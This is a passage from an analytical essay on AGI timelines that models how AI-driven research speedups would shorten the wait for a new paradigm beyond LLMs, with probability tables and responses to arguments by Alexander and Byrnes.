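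The result also depends on the 80% chance that current methods deliver within five years if they suffice at all. Raising that chance to 100% would add 10 points to every figure in the middle column, which is more than the threefold speedup adds.

### When the first stage is late or weak

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. Whatever LLMs lack might also be what they need to automate research. If they can't learn from experience, for example, they may be poor at long research projects as well as at running a business. The first stage would then come later, or provide a smaller speedup, in the case where an insight is missing and the speedup is needed to find it.

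If the speedup starts in year 6 instead of year 2, the five-year chance for an advance like deep learning stays at 24%, whatever the multiplier. The medians get worse too:

| Speedup | Starts in year 2 | Starts in year 4 | Starts in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 5x | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 25x | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

Suppose that in the new-paradigm branch a threefold speedup is equally likely to start in year 2 or year 6. The dependence then cancels half of what the speedup added, lowering the five-year chance from 41% to 32% and the undecided forecaster's overall chance of AGI from 60% to 56%.

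It also changes what people should conclude from seeing the first stage arrive. A forecaster might see a 50% chance that an insight is missing, and expect the first stage to arrive on time with 90% probability if nothing is missing but only 50% if something is. The chance that something is missing then falls to 36% if the first stage arrives on time and rises to 83% if it doesn't. Because an early speedup is more likely when no new paradigm is needed, forecasters who average over both cases to get a start date will set it too early for the case where one is needed.

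The dependence may be weaker than this, because a substantial speedup seems to have arrived already, at least at Anthropic. If a 1.7x speedup applied to the search from today and never grew, the median wait for an advance like deep learning would be 9.4 years, and the five-year chance would be 35%. That is closer to the figure for a threefold speedup in year 2 than to the figure for no speedup. But this argument works only if the speedup extends to the search for concepts.

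*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* describes a future in which an enormous measured speedup hardly shortens the wait for a missing insight. LLMs improve themselves within their own paradigm until they can perhaps do, in minutes or hours, familiar kinds of work that would take a person a thousand years. They still make absurd mistakes about simple sums and can't come up with a new idea. Forecasters could tell that something was wrong if the first stage came late, but in this future it arrives on time and every measurement of coding and engineering would look excellent.

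### If ideas get harder to find

Alexander considers the objection that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, so the next paradigm should take longer to find than the last. He replies in Astral Codex Ten that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems will soon add to their number. Alexander therefore regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

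This is a fair defence of the nine and sixteen years, but it creates a problem for the speedups. If the field needs ever more researchers just to keep the interval constant, then a constant multiplier gives it only a head start. Suppose that research effort triples every year without AI, and that the insight requires the total effort the field would have accumulated by its unaided date. A one-off speedup in year 2 then gives these medians:

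| One-off speedup | Like the transformer | Like deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| 3x | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 5x | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| 25x | 6.1 | 13.1 |

A 25x speedup brings the insight less than three years closer, because the field would have been doing 25 times as much research within three years anyway. The chance of an advance like deep learning within five years rises only from 24% to 27% with a 3x speedup, and to 33% with a 25x speedup.

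The 3x rows of the earlier tables would hold only if research effort grew 27-fold every year after the speedup starts, instead of threefold. An advance like deep learning would then arrive after 6.7 years, by which time AI would be multiplying research effort by nearly 30,000. For an advance like the transformer, the factor would be about 170. A factor of 170 is conceivable if automated researchers keep improving, but 30,000 would need something close to a full intelligence explosion, which is hard to reconcile with a branch in which current methods have stalled.

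This version is probably too pessimistic. It applies a law about steady gains in efficiency to the discovery of a single idea, which may have been within reach all along. If the idea doesn't get harder to find, so that each researcher has the same small chance of finding it every year, tripling the number of researchers cuts the expected wait to a third. Alexander's list of landmarks is weak evidence that the field's growth has more than made up for any added difficulty. The gap between the multi-layer perceptron (1967) and modern deep learning (2010) was 43 years, and the following gaps were seven, five and two. However, the recent entries are smaller advances, and a list compiled today will include more small advances from the last few years than from the 1980s.

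The true figure for a given insight presumably lies between the two sets of tables, which differ from each other much more than the results for a 5x and a 25x speedup do. The same reasoning makes Alexander's upper bound less secure. If companies can't keep expanding their research staff at recent rates, some of the AI labour will only replace growth already assumed in the nine- and sixteen-year figures.

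### A multiplier that rises gradually

No laboratory will go from no speedup to a fivefold one overnight, but a gradual rise has little effect on the wait if year 2 is the middle of the rise rather than its beginning. If the pace climbs in a straight line from 1 today to 5 in year 4, the field does as much research in those four years as it would with a sudden jump in year 2. An exponential climb produces somewhat less research because most of the increase comes late. For an advance like deep learning, replacing the sudden jump with an exponential climb moves the median wait from 4.8 to 5.2 years and lowers the chance of finding it within five years from 52% to 48%.

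If the speedup rises from year 2 to year 6, the median wait is 6.8 years and the chance of finding the insight within five years is 33%. A forecaster who starts the speedup when the Automated Coder arrives overestimates the wait, because AI is already speeding up research by then.

### From the insight to a working system

These figures cover only the time until somebody has the idea, not the time needed to develop it. The transformer was published in 2017, and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success, appeared five years later. If a new paradigm needed two years of development that AI couldn't shorten, the insight would have to arrive by year 3 for AGI to arrive by year 5. With a threefold speedup from year 2, this delay lowers the chance that an advance like deep learning arrives in time from 41% to 24%, which is also the chance with no speedup and no delay. If AI speeds up development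 as much as the search, the chance is 36%.

Alexander replies that companies spent most of those five years scaling up, which they have now done. He argues that if somebody found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes, who expects the new paradigm to need very little computing power, also predicts a short delay. He thinks a full training run might take a couple of weeks, and he puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years or less. The case for a short delay therefore doesn't depend on how much computing power the new method needs, since Alexander's argument relies on existing data centres and Byrnes's does not.

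The weaker part of Alexander's reply is the condition that a laboratory is willing to bet on a new paradigm. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that leading companies won't take that risk while LLMs still improve with more computing power. Until that changes, the companies with the best AI researchers, human or artificial, will mostly use them to improve LLMs, and the speedup they report will do little for the search. If scaling ever stops working, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try out existing proposals, after which progress resumes from where it left off. The wait would then be far shorter than any median in this section, but only if one of those proposals turns out to be right. If none does, the companies will start searching in earnest only when LLMs stall, so the formula should count the speedup from that date.
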